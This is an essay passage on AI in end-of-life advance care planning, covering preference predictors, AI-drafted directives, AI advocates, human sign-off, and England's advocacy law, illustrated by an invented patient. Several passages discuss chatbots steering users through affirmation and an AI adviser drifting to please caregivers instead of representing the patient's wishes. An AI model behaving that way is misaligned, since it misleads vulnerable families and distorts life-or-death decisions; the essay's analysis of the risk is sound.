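The argument also raises the standard for the tools. Buchanan and Brock meant a choice by a competent person who understands what she is agreeing to. Someone who ticks a box about feeding tubes without knowing what they involve has made a much weaker choice. One of the Taiwanese physicians said many people think a feeding tube through the nose is routine, when it is extremely uncomfortable. So a tool that gets more people to complete a form does not necessarily give them more control over their care.

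Funer and Hempeler also argue that if making predictions accurate enough would take more work than helping people to write directives, as one critic of predictors has suggested, then directives should come first. Some of this work can start without better language models. A shared electronic record would let staff at any hospital read a directive even if the paper form is in a desk drawer, and an automatic reminder based on age or diagnosis can prompt a doctor to raise the subject.

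### Letting AI write the first draft

AI can also predict a person's wishes early enough for the person to check the prediction. A personalised patient preference predictor (P4) is a program that uses data about an individual to estimate what they would choose. Earp and colleagues describe a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a P4 "auto-fill" an advance directive while the person still has capacity. The person would then approve or edit the draft, with their family's help if they wanted it. Milian and Bhattacharyya have proposed a similar P4-assisted living will.

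In Ruth's case, a program might have read her emails and medical records when she was 66 and drafted answers to 30 questions. It might have answered yes to antibiotics, yes to a feeding tube for up to a month, and no to an operation on her windpipe. Ruth would have reviewed the answers, corrected the wrong ones and signed the list. Her signature would turn the program's guesses into her own expressed wishes, which surrogates are usually expected to follow before any other standard.

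This would help make directives less vague, because few people would write 30 answers from scratch. But a long draft is tedious to check. If Ruth had skimmed it and signed, her children would treat the document as her own choices when it actually contained predictions of them. In one way that is worse than giving them a prediction labelled as one, since they would have no reason to doubt it.

How much this matters depends on how carefully people edit. In the Singapore study, participants accepted nine recommendations that contradicted what they had just chosen, which is some cause for concern. A drafting tool could ask for the person's own answers to the most important questions before showing its suggestions. It could also encourage people to say their choices aloud before signing, as the Taiwanese hospital teams do. The finished directive could mark which answers the person wrote, which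 they edited and which they only accepted. A doctor might reasonably give more weight to a sentence Ruth had rewritten than to one she had left unchanged.

Funer and Hempeler favour using predictions to prompt reflection. They give the example of an algorithm that tells users what percentage of similar people would want CPR if the chance of leaving hospital alive were above 30%. Users still have to decide for themselves, but the figure exerts some pressure, because a person who learns that 80% of people like them would refuse CPR may feel odd about accepting it.

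### How a helpful tool can steer

An AI can influence a person's answers without suggesting any. One PreCare user learned from the site that CPR fails more often than it succeeds. The user refused all treatments, and said they would probably have accepted all of them without the assistants. This could be a good example of informed choice, and the user was pleased with it, but the treatments on the form also include antibiotics for severe infections, and a low success rate for CPR is no reason to refuse those. A follow-up question about each treatment would have shown whether the user had considered them separately or had refused them all because of what they learned about CPR.

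To guard against bias, Hsu and colleagues had physicians and social workers check that the information was balanced, and they limited the interviewing assistant to giving feedback and asking follow-up questions. But feedback can still steer users. One said that the assistant's encouragement and affirmation made them want to go deeper into the topic. An assistant that affirms whatever users say may lead them to treat a passing thought as a settled wish. Another user wanted to skip parts of the site but felt bad about not responding after the assistant had answered them. People who are reluctant to ignore a chatbot's questions may also be reluctant to reject its summary of their values.

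A less visible influence is how people word their questions. Earp and colleagues, who defend preference predictors, accept that language models are sensitive to how prompts are phrased. Critics they cite argue that even politeness and word choice can change a model's performance. Two people with the same values might therefore get different accounts of a treatment because one sounded more frightened, and neither would know, since each would see only one conversation.

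The best evidence on how well medical chatbots help laypeople comes from outside advance care planning. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,298 people to use either a language model or another source of information, then asked them to identify the likely condition in ten medical scenarios and decide what to do about it. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* reports that the models could produce correct answers, but people who used them did not make meaningfully better decisions. This was partly because users often did not know what information to provide and slight changes in a question led to very different answers, according to Bangor University's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026).

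The models in that study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may be better at getting the information they need from users. PreCare's design also avoids part of the problem, because the assistant leads the interview and the most important medical questions are already on the page. But a bad conversation is harder to detect in ACP. The researchers could mark answers to the study's scenarios as right or wrong, whereas if a chatbot nudges someone towards refusing a ventilator, the result looks like any other sincere preference.

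Doctors and relatives also steer people, as the story of the silent patient suggests, and a chatbot's conversations are easier to inspect than theirs because hospitals don't transcribe every family discussion. But one badly worded instruction in a national planning tool could push thousands of people the same way, whereas individual doctors' biases vary.

### Whether planning changes care

Better planning tools are worth much less if planning has little effect on treatment. In 2021 three American palliative care specialists, Morrison, Meier and Arnold, argued that research had not shown that ACP leads to care matching patients' wishes. Hsu and colleagues view ACP more favourably, citing studies, including a 2010 randomised trial in elderly patients, as evidence that it improves patients' quality of life and reduces unwanted treatment.

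High rates of agreement between directives and care, like those in the survey of deceased older Americans, do not settle the dispute. Some people who ask for limited care would receive it anyway, because their doctors and families already favour it. To show that planning made the difference, researchers need to compare people who planned with similar people who did not.

Funer and Hempeler acknowledge that ACP's record is mixed. They blame low uptake, shallow reflection, bad timing and poor links with clinical work, and argue that these failings call for better forms of planning. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to abandon ACP because of poor programmes. But it also makes the case for ACP hard to refute, since supporters can treat every disappointing result as a reason to build a better tool. To avoid this, supporters would need to say in advance what result would change their minds.

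Even an AI that is excellent at eliciting people's wishes might have only a modest effect. Suppose that five things must go right: the person forms a settled wish, the record expresses it, staff find the record, it applies to the decision, and they follow it. If each has an independent 80% chance (an invented figure), the plan succeeds about 33% of the time. A perfect AI would raise the first two chances to 100%, but the plan would still succeed only about 51% of the time, because the last three steps depend on hospitals and on events that no interview can control.

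Research on digital tools has mostly measured the early steps. Funer and Hempeler cite a review of web-based programmes that found high satisfaction, better knowledge and communication, and more documentation. Two research groups in Singapore plan to go further with randomised trials. Duke-NUS Medical School's *My Voice (Cancer)* describes a trial of a tool that produces a document for patients to share with doctors and care partners. The trial will follow both patients and partners over time. The other trial is part of the project on tools for family caregivers, and Foo says in *NUS Telehealth Core* that it will start soon. Neither has reported results. The trials will help resolve the dispute only if they compare the treatment patients receive with the treatment they wanted, which takes years because many participants will keep their capacity or stay well.

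Planning might also be worthwhile for its effect on relatives. Hsu et al. and Arioz et al. both cite evidence that it reduces caregivers' anxiety. A daughter who knows what her mother wanted may feel less guilty about a decision, even if the doctors would have reached it without her.

### People who never planned

None of these tools can help a patient who is already unconscious and has never discussed their wishes. Easier access would reduce the number of such patients. BioSpectrum Asia's *Singapore announces launch of digital advance care planning tool* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Singapore introduced myACP, a free online tool that lets generally healthy people record their wishes without meeting a facilitator. But some people will always avoid thinking about death, others will have an accident before they make a plan, and some have never had the capacity to make one.

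An AI that elicits people's wishes is of limited help to those with no one to speak for them, like six of the Singapore participants. It could leave each of them with a clear record, but a stranger would still have to find it and decide how it applied to an illness the person had not imagined.

A rule that limited AI to the planning stage would therefore leave decisions about these patients to a relative's guess or a clinician's view of their best interests, even if a predictor could do better. Funer and Hempeler do not propose such a rule. They think a predictor could be valuable when a patient has left no guidance, as long as work on it does not take money and attention away from helping people choose for themselves.

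## AI that predicts while a relative decides

When a patient like Ruth can no longer speak and her form does not settle the decision, a preference predictor could help her family by estimating what she would choose. A relative could weigh the estimate alongside their own memories of her, or ignore it. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) argues that relatives with legal authority to decide should also choose what part a predictor plays.

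### A second opinion about the patient

A predictor doesn't have to be very accurate to help, as long as it makes different mistakes from the relative. As an invented example, suppose Ruth's daughter and a predictor would each get about 70% of yes-or-no decisions like this one right, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would be right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, so they would agree in 58% of cases. When they agreed, they would be right 49 times out of 58, or about 84%. When they disagreed, each would have a 50% chance of being right.

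Much of this gain disappears if the relative's and the predictor's mistakes have the same cause. Relatives tend to project their own wishes onto the patient, and a predictor built on a daughter's answers about her mother would reproduce that bias. The daughter might then mistake the matching prediction for independent confirmation.

A predictor might also ease the strain of deciding alone. Kusterbeck reports, from an interview with the bioethicist David Wendler, that surrogates feel responsible for the death if they stop treatment and feel bad about putting the patient through more treatment if they don't. In their 2026 reply to critics, Earp and colleagues suggest that relatives may take comfort from a prediction based on information about their own loved one. That seems plausible for a daughter who leans towards refusing the operation but is afraid of being wrong.

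But a prediction could also unsettle a relative who felt sure. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, interviewed people who had acted as surrogates. Most supported using a predictor if it made surrogates more accurate, but they thought the surrogate should decide how to use it. Some would not use one because they were confident they knew what the patient wanted. They may be wrong, but their confidence probably spares them some distress. Patients seem to value their relatives' judgment less than the relatives do. The 2024 proposal by Earp and colleagues cites research in which only 21.8% of patients still put family involvement first after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want.

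Some of the strain on relatives has causes that a prediction would not remove. Olszewski, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for a Randomized Trial of a Scalable, Interactive Tool*, point to infrequent conversations with clinicians, failure to discuss the prognosis, and relatives who are unprepared and overwhelmed. Their trial tests a tool meant to support surrogates through these decisions. If better preparation relieves most of the distress, the main argument for predictors will be accuracy.

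A prediction could still help surrogates who put the patient's well-being ahead of her likely choice, as most did in the survey of hospital surrogates. *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement* (Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes using AI predictions to improve best-interests decisions. Knowing how much Ruth valued conversation, for instance, would help anyone judge whether a life with little speech would be good for her.

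### Predicting from similar people

Wendler and Annette Rid set out a population-based predictor in 2014. As Earp and colleagues describe the design, researchers would first survey a large, representative sample of the public, asking respondents to choose treatments in hypothetical situations and give details such as age, gender and insurance status. The researchers would then work out how these details correlate with the choices. When a patient lost capacity, staff would enter her details and her medical situation, and the program would estimate what she would choose and how confident the family could be in the estimate.

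Ruth's daughter might learn that 70% (an invented figure) of women in their seventies with a similar background would refuse an operation on the windpipe if they had a one in five chance of going home with help. Knowing that refusal is common might make it easier to defend to her brother. But the 30% who would accept are also women like Ruth, and the calculation leaves out the sentence on her form, her remark about the nursing home and her persistence with the exercises she hated, any of which might place her in one group or the other.

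The estimate also depends on which respondents count as similar to Ruth. She is a widow whose husband spent four months on a ventilator, and that probably matters more than her insurance. If the researchers compared her only with widows who had such an experience, they might have just 40 respondents left, and a result of 70% would then have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. The program also couldn't predict much about whether she would want three more weeks on the ventilator followed by a decision, unless the survey had included a similar choice.

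### Predicting from the patient's own words

A P4 would use data about Ruth herself. Its developers would start with a language model already trained on a huge collection of text to predict the next word or word fragment. They would then fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on a much smaller collection of text by or about her. This changes the probabilities the model assigns to different words, so its output comes to reflect her writing. To give medical records more influence than, say, shopping history, the developers could train the model on those records more times.

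Earp and colleagues list several kinds of data, which developers could combine.

| Data for a P4 | What it might be in Ruth's case |
|---|---|
| The patient's writing and records of past choices | Emails, letters, and notes on her hip replacement |
| Her answers to questions about hypothetical treatment | A questionnaire she completed at a check-up |
| Her choices in experiments designed to reveal trade-offs | A phone game that sets extra months of life against independence |
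| Answers from people close to her, probably collected after she loses capacity | Her children's views of what she would want |
| Any of these, added to a model already trained on population data | A survey-based starting point that her emails then adjust |

Ruth's daughter could use a P4 to predict her mother's choice in this decision, including the middle course that no survey had covered. It might estimate a 65% chance that her mother would refuse the operation outright and an 80% chance that she would accept three more weeks on the ventilator first (these figures are also invented). The design also covers how strongly a patient holds each preference and how she would want others to reach the decision, so a P4 might predict whether Ruth would have wanted her children to overrule the form if they agreed with each other.

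The P4 has its clearest advantage with patients whose wishes differ from those of similar people. The 2024 proposal opens with S, a 26-year-old in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A survey might show that most young women like her would refuse continued tube feeding. If S had written things suggesting she would accept it, a P4 might detect this, whereas a population-based predictor would make the same prediction for her as for the others.

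In 2024 the evidence that any of this would work came mainly from other fields. Language models could predict people's film ratings and their answers to survey questions, and Earp and colleagues conceded that it was "no small leap" from there to life-or-death decisions about health. (Later tests bear on accuracy, a question of its own.)

Time is another difficulty. Ruth's doctors need a decision within the week, and before then somebody would have to find her emails, get permission to use them, and build and check the model. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that predictors must be clinically relevant as well as technically feasible. Its case study is neuro-intensive care, where patients have severe brain injuries and decisions can't wait. Earp and colleagues accept that doctors may have to use a population-based predictor when there is too little time or data for a P4. Ideally,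 the patient would have given permission in advance, but if not, a surrogate could give it. Earp and colleagues take no position on whether to go ahead if neither has agreed.

### Marchegiani's dilemma

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a P4 fails no matter what evidence of their preferences the patient left. She requires its output to be close to what the patient would have chosen and to be grounded in beliefs and values the patient expressed. A P4 that guessed correctly from patterns among other people would meet only the first requirement, and would lose its main advantage over a survey.

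Her example is Alice, who is unconscious with brain damage after a car crash and would be completely paralysed if she survived. Suppose that a month earlier, in a long exchange with a close friend about a right-to-die case, Alice wrote that she could think of nothing worse than being paralysed, brain-damaged and attached to a machine. A P4 trained on this message might correctly predict that she would refuse life support. But her family could then read the message themselves, and they would learn more from it because they could see how recent it was, whom she was writing to and whether she was joking. Fine-tuning removes that context.

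If Alice had never written anything relevant, the P4 would still produce an answer, using patterns the original model had learned from the general public. In Marchegiani's illustration, these might link a taste for Chinese takeaways and horror films with refusing life support. The answer would in effect be a population-based prediction, but more misleading than Rid and Wendler's, because the family would assume that it reflected Alice's values. They could not check this, since no reliable method exists for tracing a fine-tuned model's output to a particular message. They would find the answer even harder to doubt if the P4 wrote in the first person and in Alice's style.

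Marchegiani considers mixed evidence the most realistic case. In this version, Alice belonged for most of her life to a church that regards withdrawing life support from paralysed people as a sin, and she often repeated this view. Recently she told a friend that she was having doubts, but she kept expressing the old view to her family because she feared their judgment. A P4 would probably reproduce the view that appeared more often. Giving private conversations extra weight would not help, because she expressed both views in private and at around the same time.

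### Showing the evidence instead

Marchegiani's alternative is the Patient Preference Retriever, a program that searches the patient's messages and records. A clinician types in a question about treatment, and the program finds the passages closest to it in meaning. It does this with vector search, which converts text into lists of numbers that are similar when the meanings are similar. The program sorts the passages into evidence for and against the treatment and shows each in the patient's exact words, with its date, context and a link to the source. The relatives and clinicians interpret the evidence as a whole.

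For Ruth, the search might find an email she wrote at 66: "Four months on that machine and they knew he'd never come off it. Never let them do that to me." It might also find a message from after her hip operation: "Hated every minute. Walked to the shop today." (Both messages are invented for this example.) The email would support her son's claim that by "prolonged" she meant treatment with no prospect of recovery, and his sister could check the email herself. An estimate of 65% would give them much less to discuss.

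This openness reduces privacy. Marchegiani acknowledges that a search could reveal a patient's affair or sexual orientation, and expose other people who wrote to the patient. She suggests that an impartial reviewer, bound by confidentiality, could see the results first. In Marchegiani's example, Alice hid her religious doubts from her family, and the retriever would show them those doubts word for word. A reviewer who withheld the doubts would protect Alice's secret but also remove the best evidence of what she had come to believe.

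The retriever also does less to relieve the strain on relatives, who may be left with contradictory quotations and little time to decide. Marchegiani regards this as a strength because the contradictions are real. She is right that a false answer is a poor way to deal with uncertainty, but some relatives will want help weighing the evidence as well as finding it.

### When the evidence is scattered or indirect

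The dilemma is convincing when a patient left either a clear statement or nothing relevant. In between, it depends on people being able to recognize any preference the data contain, and sometimes they can't. Suppose Ruth's emails contain six independent remarks, each 1.5 times as likely to come from someone who would refuse the operation as from someone who would accept it. Starting from even odds, one remark raises the chance that she would refuse to 60%, and all six raise it to about 92% (odds of 1.5⁶, or about 11 to 1). A tired daughter reading six unremarkable comments about hospitals, gardening and her aunt's last illness would probably not come close to that figure.

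A model that combined many weak clues properly would therefore add something that reading does not. But the calculation works only if the clues are independent. If Ruth made the same complaint to six friends in one bad week, the six remarks are little more evidence than one. Marchegiani expects a P4 to go wrong here by mistaking repetition for strength of feeling. Her argument is a good one against building a P4 that way, but it doesn't show that prediction can add nothing.

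Her retriever also depends on interpretation. In her sample results, it lists Alice's registration as an organ donor among the signs that she may not have wanted life-sustaining treatment, though many donors would want every effort made to save them first. It also counts "My faith is a big part of who I am", from an email to a new colleague, as evidence that she may have wanted treatment to continue, though that depends on the faith. A person or program had to decide that these passages were relevant and which side they supported. Relatives who read the quotations can disagree with how the program classified them, but they won't see any passages it missed.

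A combined design might avoid much of the dilemma. The program could retrieve the passages, then give them to a language model along with their dates and recipients and ask for an estimate that cites the passages it relies on. The daughter would then have both an estimate and passages she could use to challenge it. Marchegiani objects that years of messages would not fit into a model's prompt, but her search method could select the ones to include. The citations would still need checking, because a language model can cite a passage that had little effect on its answer.

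If a patient left nothing relevant and nobody knows what she wanted, a prediction still seems better than nothing, provided the family knows that it describes what similar people choose. Developers could test how much the personal data contribute by running the model twice, once with the patient's writings and once with only her age and medical situation. If the two answers match, the family should treat the prediction as one about people like her.

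### Mistakes with unequal costs

A predictor's mistakes also depend on whose choices or records go into it. Ahmad (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making*, considers do-not-resuscitate (DNR) orders, which tell staff not to attempt CPR. In the United States, Black patients are less likely than white patients to have one, so a program trained on hospital records could learn to predict from a patient's race that he would want CPR. The difference may partly reflect what patients want and partly reflect mistrust or poor communication. Forcing the program to recommend DNR orders at equal rates would erase any real difference in wishes, while leaving its predictions unadjusted would preserve the effects of poor communication. Ahmad expects models built on a patient's own data to do much better, though they too depend on records that often leave out the preferences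 of marginalised patients.

He also argues that developers should not treat all errors alike. If a program wrongly predicts that a patient would refuse CPR, she may die, whereas if it wrongly predicts that she would accept CPR, doctors and relatives can still review the mistake. Developers can account for this by giving the first error more weight. Suppose they count a wrong DNR recommendation as four times as bad as a wrong recommendation to attempt CPR. If p is the probability that the patient would refuse CPR, the expected harm of recommending a DNR order is 4(1 − p), and the expected harm of recommending CPR is p. The two are equal when p is 0.8, so the program should recommend a DNR order only when p is above 0.8.

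That factor of four is a moral judgment, and a family might not share it. Ruth's daughter fears that her mother will spend years in a state she dreaded. Once Ruth could breathe unaided, nobody could undo the decision to operate by switching off the ventilator. If the program reported only a recommendation to operate, the daughter might take it as a prediction of her mother's choice, even though the program could have estimated a 75% chance that Ruth would refuse surgery. The daughter needs to see that estimate separately from any rule for acting on it.

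### How far practice has come

Ahmad works at the University of Washington and at Harborview Medical Center in Seattle, where researchers are exploring these systems. His 2025 paper proposes an ethical framework and illustrates it with scenarios, but does not show that a predictor works for Harborview's patients. That October, he wrote that AI surrogates had not yet entered clinical practice because of their ethical and technical limitations.

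Later publications describe development work rather than use in hospitals. Earp and colleagues reported in 2026 that they were working on a detailed prototype but had not yet completed and formally tested it. They cited another team's early prototype, which used somewhat different machine-learning methods, as a sign that the idea was feasible.

Several researchers behind the 2024 design work at the National University of Singapore. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a project at the proof-of-concept stage. The system learns from a person's responses to structured scenarios while they can still take part, so it does not depend on old emails as the 2024 design does. It applies what it has learned to new scenarios, shows which values each recommendation is based on and points out inconsistencies. The team hopes to help caregivers and older people who live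 without close family.

NUS Medicine cites as evidence 86.7% agreement with an early prototype, ACPAgent, but the figure overstates how well the prototype predicted participants' choices. The result supports further work on the scenario-based approach, but a hospital can learn almost nothing from it about a model fine-tuned on a patient's letters.

Hospitals already use AI to identify patients who may need palliative care. Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI ‘heat map’ driving Mayo’s palliative care expansion* describes one such tool at the Mayo Clinic, which increased timely referrals by 44% in a randomised trial. The tool does not predict what patients want, and a member of the palliative care team monitors its output. Clinicians were still sceptical of its recommendations until the team had built a relationship with them. According to Jacob Strand, who chairs palliative care at Mayo, they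 wanted to know what went into the model and why it would benefit their patient. Ruth's daughter would have at least as much reason to ask such questions about a P4, but a fine-tuned P4 could not show her which of her mother's words had led to its answer.

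## AI that argues for the patient, subject to human approval

Relatives and doctors can know what a patient wanted and still do something else, as participant 15 in the Singapore study did in his mother's last hours. An AI advocate could have repeated her wishes. Such an AI states a patient's recorded wishes and argues for them, but has no power to decide.

### The case for an advocate

The best argument for an AI advocate is that people can reject what it says. If it misread Ruth's record, her children could check its claims against her own words and ignore it. If it read the record correctly, they would hear something that a rushed family meeting might have missed. A fluent argument can still persuade people of the wrong thing, but a mistaken argument does less harm than a mistaken decision that takes effect without human approval.

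An AI advocate also has no inheritance to gain and no grief to cope with. Participants saw ACPAgent as neutral. Sim and colleagues connect this with earlier research suggesting that people facing a loss are more willing to delegate to an AI because they think it has no selfish motives. Participant 2 suggested that an agent could act as "an independent assessor or recommender", so that the decision would not fall entirely on participant 1's children. The researchers also warn that people may hand over hard choices to avoid blame, and may get worse at making them.

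Neutrality also depends on who runs the system. Participant 7 said his trust would depend on "who owns the bot". A hospital short of intensive care beds, for example, has an interest in how strongly its AI advocate argues for stopping treatment.

### Why advocacy might come before the other roles

Sim and colleagues call advocacy the most feasible and desirable role for AI over the next 5 to 10 years, largely because the alternatives face bigger obstacles. Decision-support tools and AI proxies with human sign-off need relatives or professionals to interpret or approve what the AI produces, and ageing societies are running short of those people. An AI that makes decisions, with or without sign-off, needs legal recognition from governments.

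An AI advocate could also help people apply their broad values to decisions about particular treatments, which many find hard. If it recorded a person's reasons for each choice, it could repeat those reasons when a relative challenged the choice.

The forecast is the researchers' judgment, and their study did not test it. In the workshops, ACPAgent made recommendations to the people who had trained it. It did not argue with a doctor or a relative, so the workshops can't show whether either would listen. Advocacy may also need more legal support than the forecast implies. According to Asia Research News, responsible use would require legal recognition for advocacy, a connection to national records and stronger data protection. Without a duty to consider the AI's arguments, a busy doctor could leave it switched off.

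Sim and colleagues set three conditions for making advocacy feasible:

- **Users must learn that preferences change.** If Ruth had believed at 66 that her wishes were settled for life, she would have had no reason to correct the record, and the advocate might argue at 74 for something she no longer wanted.
- **Designers must define the advocacy as static or active.** A static advocate replays recorded preferences without adapting them, while an active one argues on the patient's behalf and may change along with the patient.
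- **Someone must fix its authority relative to the family and doctors.** This includes settling who made the advocate, when its work begins and when it ends.

### Repeating Ruth's words or arguing from them

Participant 2 felt the pull of both kinds of advocacy. She liked the idea of a "buddy" that would grow older with her, but worried about continual learning and still preferred the stability of fixed legal documents. (When a model should change with its user is a separate dispute.)

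Suppose that at 66, Ruth had told a program, "A month on a ventilator is fine if I have a decent chance of going home. I don't want four months of it, like my husband." Her daughter still wants to refuse the operation on Ruth's windpipe, and her son wants to accept it.

A static advocate would show them the statement and its date. This would resolve part of the dispute, since Ruth evidently did not think ten days was too long. It would also show that her chance of recovery mattered to her, as her son believed. But a static advocate could not help the children decide whether one in five is a "decent chance".

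An active advocate could go further and argue for using the roughly 20 days left in Ruth's month before anyone commits her to long-term ventilation. It might also argue that her persistence after the hip replacement suggests she would take a one in five chance. The daughter could answer that doing painful exercises to walk again is very different from accepting a life with little speech.

The suggestion about the remaining 20 days stays close to what Ruth said, but the claim about her hip is an inference she never had a chance to correct. Sim and colleagues want an agent to have clear limits on what it may interpret and to disclose what cannot be known, such as future medical advances. An active advocate could partly meet this demand by marking which claims are Ruth's words and which are its own inferences. It should probably also present the best evidence against its position. In court,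 one-sided advocacy is tolerable because the other side has a lawyer too, but Ruth's daughter has nobody to search the same records for her.

An advocate could also drift towards the views of whoever is typing. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026), a paper on AI advisers that try to please caregivers, has a useful way to check for this. It labels whether each of the adviser's replies mentions the patient's own wishes and, separately, whether it asks about them. General appeals to comfort, safety or best interests do not count unless the reply connects them to what the patient wants. If an AI kept telling Ruth's daughter that comfort mattered most, without mentioning anything Ruth had said, it would fail this check.

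### When a decision waits for approval

An advocate produces an argument, so there is no decision for anyone to approve. Ruth's children and doctors make the decision themselves, and the advocate is one of the voices they hear. A proxy with human sign-off decides first. It might conclude: "No operation now. Three more weeks on the ventilator, then stop unless she has improved." The human's task then changes from working out an answer to checking one. (How well people do that is a question for the evidence on sign-off.)

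Sim and colleagues mention clinicians and relatives as possible approvers but do not work out a procedure. The choice of approver would change how the dispute between Ruth's children ends.

| Who signs | What happens to the proxy's decision | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, in advance | It takes effect immediately, over both children's objections | Nobody checks it against her actual illness, so the AI is a legal proxy in all but name |
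| Both children, as surrogates | The daughter rejects the three weeks and the son rejects the plan to stop | Deadlock |
| Either child | It takes effect if one of them accepts the compromise | The other loses because a sibling signed first |
| Her doctor | It takes effect if the doctor agrees, whatever the children think | The doctor may approve only decisions that match her own view |
| A hospital ethics committee | The committee hears both children, then approves or refuses | It takes time, and no member knew Ruth |

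Ruth could avoid the problem in the first row by approving specific instructions in advance instead of whatever the AI later decides. But then she would have written an advance directive, and the AI would only be applying it.

The information shown to the signer matters almost as much as who signs. A doctor who sees only "no operation" has little to check. She needs the passages behind the decision, their dates and any evidence against it. The system could also ask for her own view before revealing its decision, as ACPAgent did with the Singapore participants.

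Designers also have to decide whether silence counts as consent. Suppose an AI proxy decides on Monday that doctors should stop Ruth's ventilator, and her son, who must approve the decision, hasn't replied by Friday. If silence counts, Ruth could die because he missed a message, but otherwise she stays on the ventilator, which may be what she feared most. One compromise would be to count silence as approval for a few more days of treatment but never for withdrawing it. If nobody answered a request to withdraw within 24 hours, it could pass to a second signer so that Ruth's wish to stop would not wait indefinitely.

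The system needs a rule for what happens if the signer refuses. Letting the AI revise its decision until somebody accepts it would give control to the most stubborn signer. It would be safer to return the question to the people who would have decided without the AI, and to continue treatment in the meantime. Similarly, under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* in England and Wales, doctors may provide life-sustaining treatment while they await a court ruling on a dispute, even if the patient's attorney has refused it.

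Finally, the system needs a log. Sim and colleagues want it to record the reasons for major changes, so that relatives and clinicians can question and audit a recommendation. They also want designers to specify which information can change the agent's decisions and who may supply it. Those limits would matter in Ruth's case, because her daughter could add the remark about the nursing home after the stroke and change the recommendation. The log should show who added the remark and when, what the signer saw, and any reasons for overruling the AI.

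### A human advocate who cannot decide

In England and Wales, human advocates called Independent Mental Capacity Advocates (IMCAs) already speak for patients without deciding for them. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* created the role, and its explanatory notes give older people with dementia who have lost contact with all their friends and family as an example of those who might need an advocate.

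*Persons who lack capacity* (2022), the part of the Act that covers the service, requires an NHS body to instruct an IMCA before giving serious medical treatment to a patient who lacks capacity and has nobody suitable to consult apart from paid staff. The NHS body doesn't have to instruct one if the treatment is urgent, if the patient nominated someone to consult, or if an attorney or court-appointed deputy has authority over the decision. Serious treatment includes cases where the choice is finely balanced or the consequences are serious, such as stopping life support.

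The IMCA then investigates under *The Mental Capacity Act 2005 (Independent Mental Capacity Advocates) (General) Regulations 2006*, which set out the duties for England. Where practical, the IMCA interviews the patient, examines records and talks to staff and anyone else who may know the patient's wishes. The IMCA must work out what the patient would probably want, what alternatives exist and whether another medical opinion would help, then write a report.

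The person making the decision must take this report into account but doesn't have to follow it. According to *Making decisions*, the official guidance updated in June 2025, an IMCA who thinks the report has been neglected can ask for a meeting, make a formal complaint or seek permission to take the case to the Court of Protection. The IMCA never makes the decision or offers a personal opinion on it.

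For cases where an IMCA can't discover what the patient wants, the guidance describes a "watching brief", in which the advocate asks how a proposed decision would improve or damage eight areas of the patient's life. The decision-maker then has to justify the proposal. An AI could ask the same questions, which would be a sensible alternative to guessing when the record is thin. It might ask Ruth's doctors what they expect to learn in three more weeks.

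An AI could perform some of an IMCA's tasks much more easily than others.

| What an IMCA does | Could an AI do it? |
|---|---|
| Search records for past wishes | Mostly, if it has access and someone checks what it missed |
| Meet the patient in private and find a way to communicate | Poorly, especially if the patient relies on gestures or familiar people |
| Talk to staff and others who know the patient | Partly, though people may tell a human more |
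| Ask whether doctors have considered every option | Yes |
| Write a report | Yes, with sources that the reader can check |
| Obtain a second medical opinion | It could draft the request, but a doctor would need a reason to answer it |
| Challenge the decision | It could prepare the case, but a person would have to bring it |

The law would not let an AI take over the whole role, because the regulations require a person of integrity and good character, with a criminal record check, who can act independently of whoever gives the instructions. An AI has no character to assess, but regulators could still apply the independence rule to the company or hospital that runs it, and an advocate controlled by the hospital treating Ruth would fail that test.

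The IMCA's loyalties are also less clear than the word "advocate" suggests. *The Implications of Meno's Paradox for the Mental Capacity Act 2005* points out that IMCAs are usually there to help establish the patient's best interests. An IMCA who believes a patient lacks capacity might therefore not challenge that finding, even if the patient disputes it. A designer could give an AI the narrower duty of reporting the patient's objection, whether or not it seems wise, and leave the question of best interests to others.

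An advocate also can't help unless someone makes a referral. Community Care's *Doctors' ignorance is bar to advocacy for people who lack capacity* reports that the advocacy service received only 675 referrals about serious medical treatment in its first year, from April 2007. A government review called the number disappointingly low, and doctors' opposition and lack of awareness were partly to blame. The figures are old, and the service was new at the time, but they show the weakness of leaving referrals to the people whose decisions an advocate might question.

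If Ruth lived in England, she would probably not qualify for an IMCA, because her doctors could consult her children. Neither child could decide for her unless she had given them a lasting power of attorney. Her doctors would have to consider her written statement and both children's views, then choose what they reasonably believed to be in her best interests. If she had appointed both children without saying how they should act, they would have to act jointly. They could refuse life-sustaining treatment only if the power of attorney expressly allowed it. An AI advocate could argue for Ruth in this dispute, but the IMCA service would not, because it is designed for people who have no family or friends to consult.

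### Who is left to sign

Sim and colleagues object that sign-off requires the people who are becoming scarce. Their objection is strongest for patients like the six participants without a trusted proxy, because asking a relative to approve an AI's decision would not help them.

An AI advocate still needs a person to persuade. Every hospital patient has a doctor, but many have no one who knows them. A doctor who has never met the patient can still weigh an argument that includes the patient's own words, but would find it much harder to confirm that an AI's decision was the one the patient would have made. To check properly, the doctor would have to read the same evidence and think through the same choice, and might as well make the decision. Signing off on the AI's decision saves time only if the doctor checks less thoroughly, and then the AI is closer to deciding alone.

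For patients with no relatives, the best arrangement may be an AI advocate working with a human one. If a patient had recorded their wishes while they had capacity, an IMCA could start from the patient's own words and reasons instead of piecing together their values from medical notes. The AI could also save time. Suppose, for illustration, that an IMCA spends ten hours on a case, including four searching records and drafting the report. If an AI did that work, the same staff could handle ten cases in the time they now need for six, though checking the AI's work would reduce the gain.

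An AI connected to hospital records could also alert the IMCA service when doctors propose serious treatment for a patient with no listed contacts, so the referral would not depend on a doctor remembering to make it. But the service works only during office hours, so an alert sent on a Friday night would go unanswered until Monday. Doctors could go ahead without an IMCA if the treatment was urgent.

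## AI that holds the legal authority to decide

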